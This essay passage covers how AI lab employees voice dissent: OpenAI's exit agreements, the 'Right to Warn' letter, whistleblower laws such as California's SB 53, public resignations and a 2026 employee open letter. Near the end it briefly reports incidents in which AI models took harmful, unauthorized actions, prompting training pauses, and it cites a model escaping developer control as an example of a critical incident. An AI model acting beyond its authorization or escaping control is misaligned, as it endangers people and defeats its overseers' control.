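Contracts can also silence people. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them ever to criticize the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected to lose stock worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

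Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's stock, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Within about a week the company told most former employees that it would not hold them to their promises. Kokotajlo kept his stock. His refusal mattered because it gave reporters a named person and a sum of money. But the company backed down only after Vox had published, so employees who object in private can't count on the same result.

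That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them didn't give their names. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or other violations, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to do four things:

- Stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
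- Create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
- Allow current and former employees to discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already given up the worst of its exit agreements before the letter, so the letter did not cause that change. The letter's argument about harms that are still legal had more influence, or at least matched what legislators did next.

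### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers even when no other law has been broken. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. A court can order a developer that retaliates to pay the employee's legal fees.

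The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. They must have reason to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

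The act clearly covers a researcher who tests whether a model will help make a pathogen. It might cover a philosopher who writes a model's constitution, since the text addresses weapons and human oversight, but her lawyer would have to argue that managing those risks is part of her job. It probably doesn't cover a sociotechnical researcher who studies lonely users. Her job title is one obstacle. Another is that if a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, each in a separate conversation, the deaths would not count as a single incident under the act.

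Other laws might help her. Suppose she finds that a companion chatbot is making teenagers dependent on it and that some of them are harming themselves.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Would it cover her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for the gravest safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act | Probably not |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected violation of law | Only if she reasonably believes the company broke a law |
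| Federal law on defense contractors | Employees of Pentagon contractors | Waste or lawbreaking on a contract, or a specific danger to public health or safety | Possibly, if her lab has such a contract |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of publicly traded companies | Fraud against shareholders | Only if the company misled investors |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act | Possibly, if she works in the EU |

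Several AI labs now have Pentagon contracts, so the whistleblower law for defense contractors may protect their employees. Its clause on danger to the public is broader than anything in SB 53. But Congress wrote the law with shipyards and weapons makers in mind, and a judge might decide that it doesn't apply to a consumer chatbot.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. It would also stop companies from making people waive these rights. An ethicist who studied teenagers would have a much better claim under this bill than under SB 53, but it was still awaiting a vote at the end of 2025.

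The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The act bans AI systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, so a finding about teenagers could be evidence of a violation. The directive also protects some people who go public, for instance if the authorities don't act in time. But each EU country applies it through its own law, and an employee in San Francisco would have trouble using it against her employer.

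None of these laws gives a researcher a general right to publish. They mostly protect her when she reports to an official, who may decide that nothing illegal happened and tell nobody. An ethicist whose company has blocked her paper on loneliness may have no violation to report.

### Resignations

Dissenters without legal protection can still quit and explain why in public, as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic did within days of each other in February 2026. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that their work had been to build safety guardrails. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it was for people to act on their values. Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, objected in *The New York Times* to the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared the plan would give OpenAI a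 reason to exploit the private things people tell a chatbot.

Hitzig's resignation was more useful to outsiders than Sharma's because she objected to a particular decision, OpenAI's test of advertising, and they could see that the company went ahead with it. Sharma's letter drew a lot of attention, but it was so general that nobody could tell whether Anthropic had responded to it.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build the technology first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two people still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's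 alignment science, put the chance that AI will kill everyone in the next decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

Coxon's resignation therefore produced confirmation from people with access to the same information, which a lone resignation usually can't do. It is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would tolerate an employee who publicly opposed next month's release.

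### The July 2026 letter

Two months before Coxon left, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. By September, Nolan put the number at more than 1,300. A company can punish one dissenter fairly easily, but it would struggle to replace hundreds of researchers at once.

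The letter had about as many signers as the 2007 pledge by anthropologists to refuse counterinsurgency work. But the AI employees kept building models, and they addressed the government, not their own managers. A rule that slowed every lab would put each company at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone, so it is easier for executives to support. In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and the head of Google DeepMind backed him. The letter may have encouraged them, but they also had their own reasons, including a series of incidents in which models took harmful, unauthorized actions.

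Nolan reports that, partly in response to the growing concern, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated these incidents. The pauses were a real concession, though the incidents alone might have led to them. OpenAI still began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28.

The researchers' influence depends heavily on how hard they are to replace. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), summarizing an Axios report, says that competition for the best-known researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers can criticize their employers because rivals would hire them immediately. Axios also linked their influence to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to abandon plans for another $25 million in political spending.

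Few lab ethicists have that kind of bargaining power. An ethicist who wants to stop a harmful product may do better to persuade a dozen of the lab's best engineers to object with her than to resign alone. They would need to object before the release, while the company still needs their work to finish the product.
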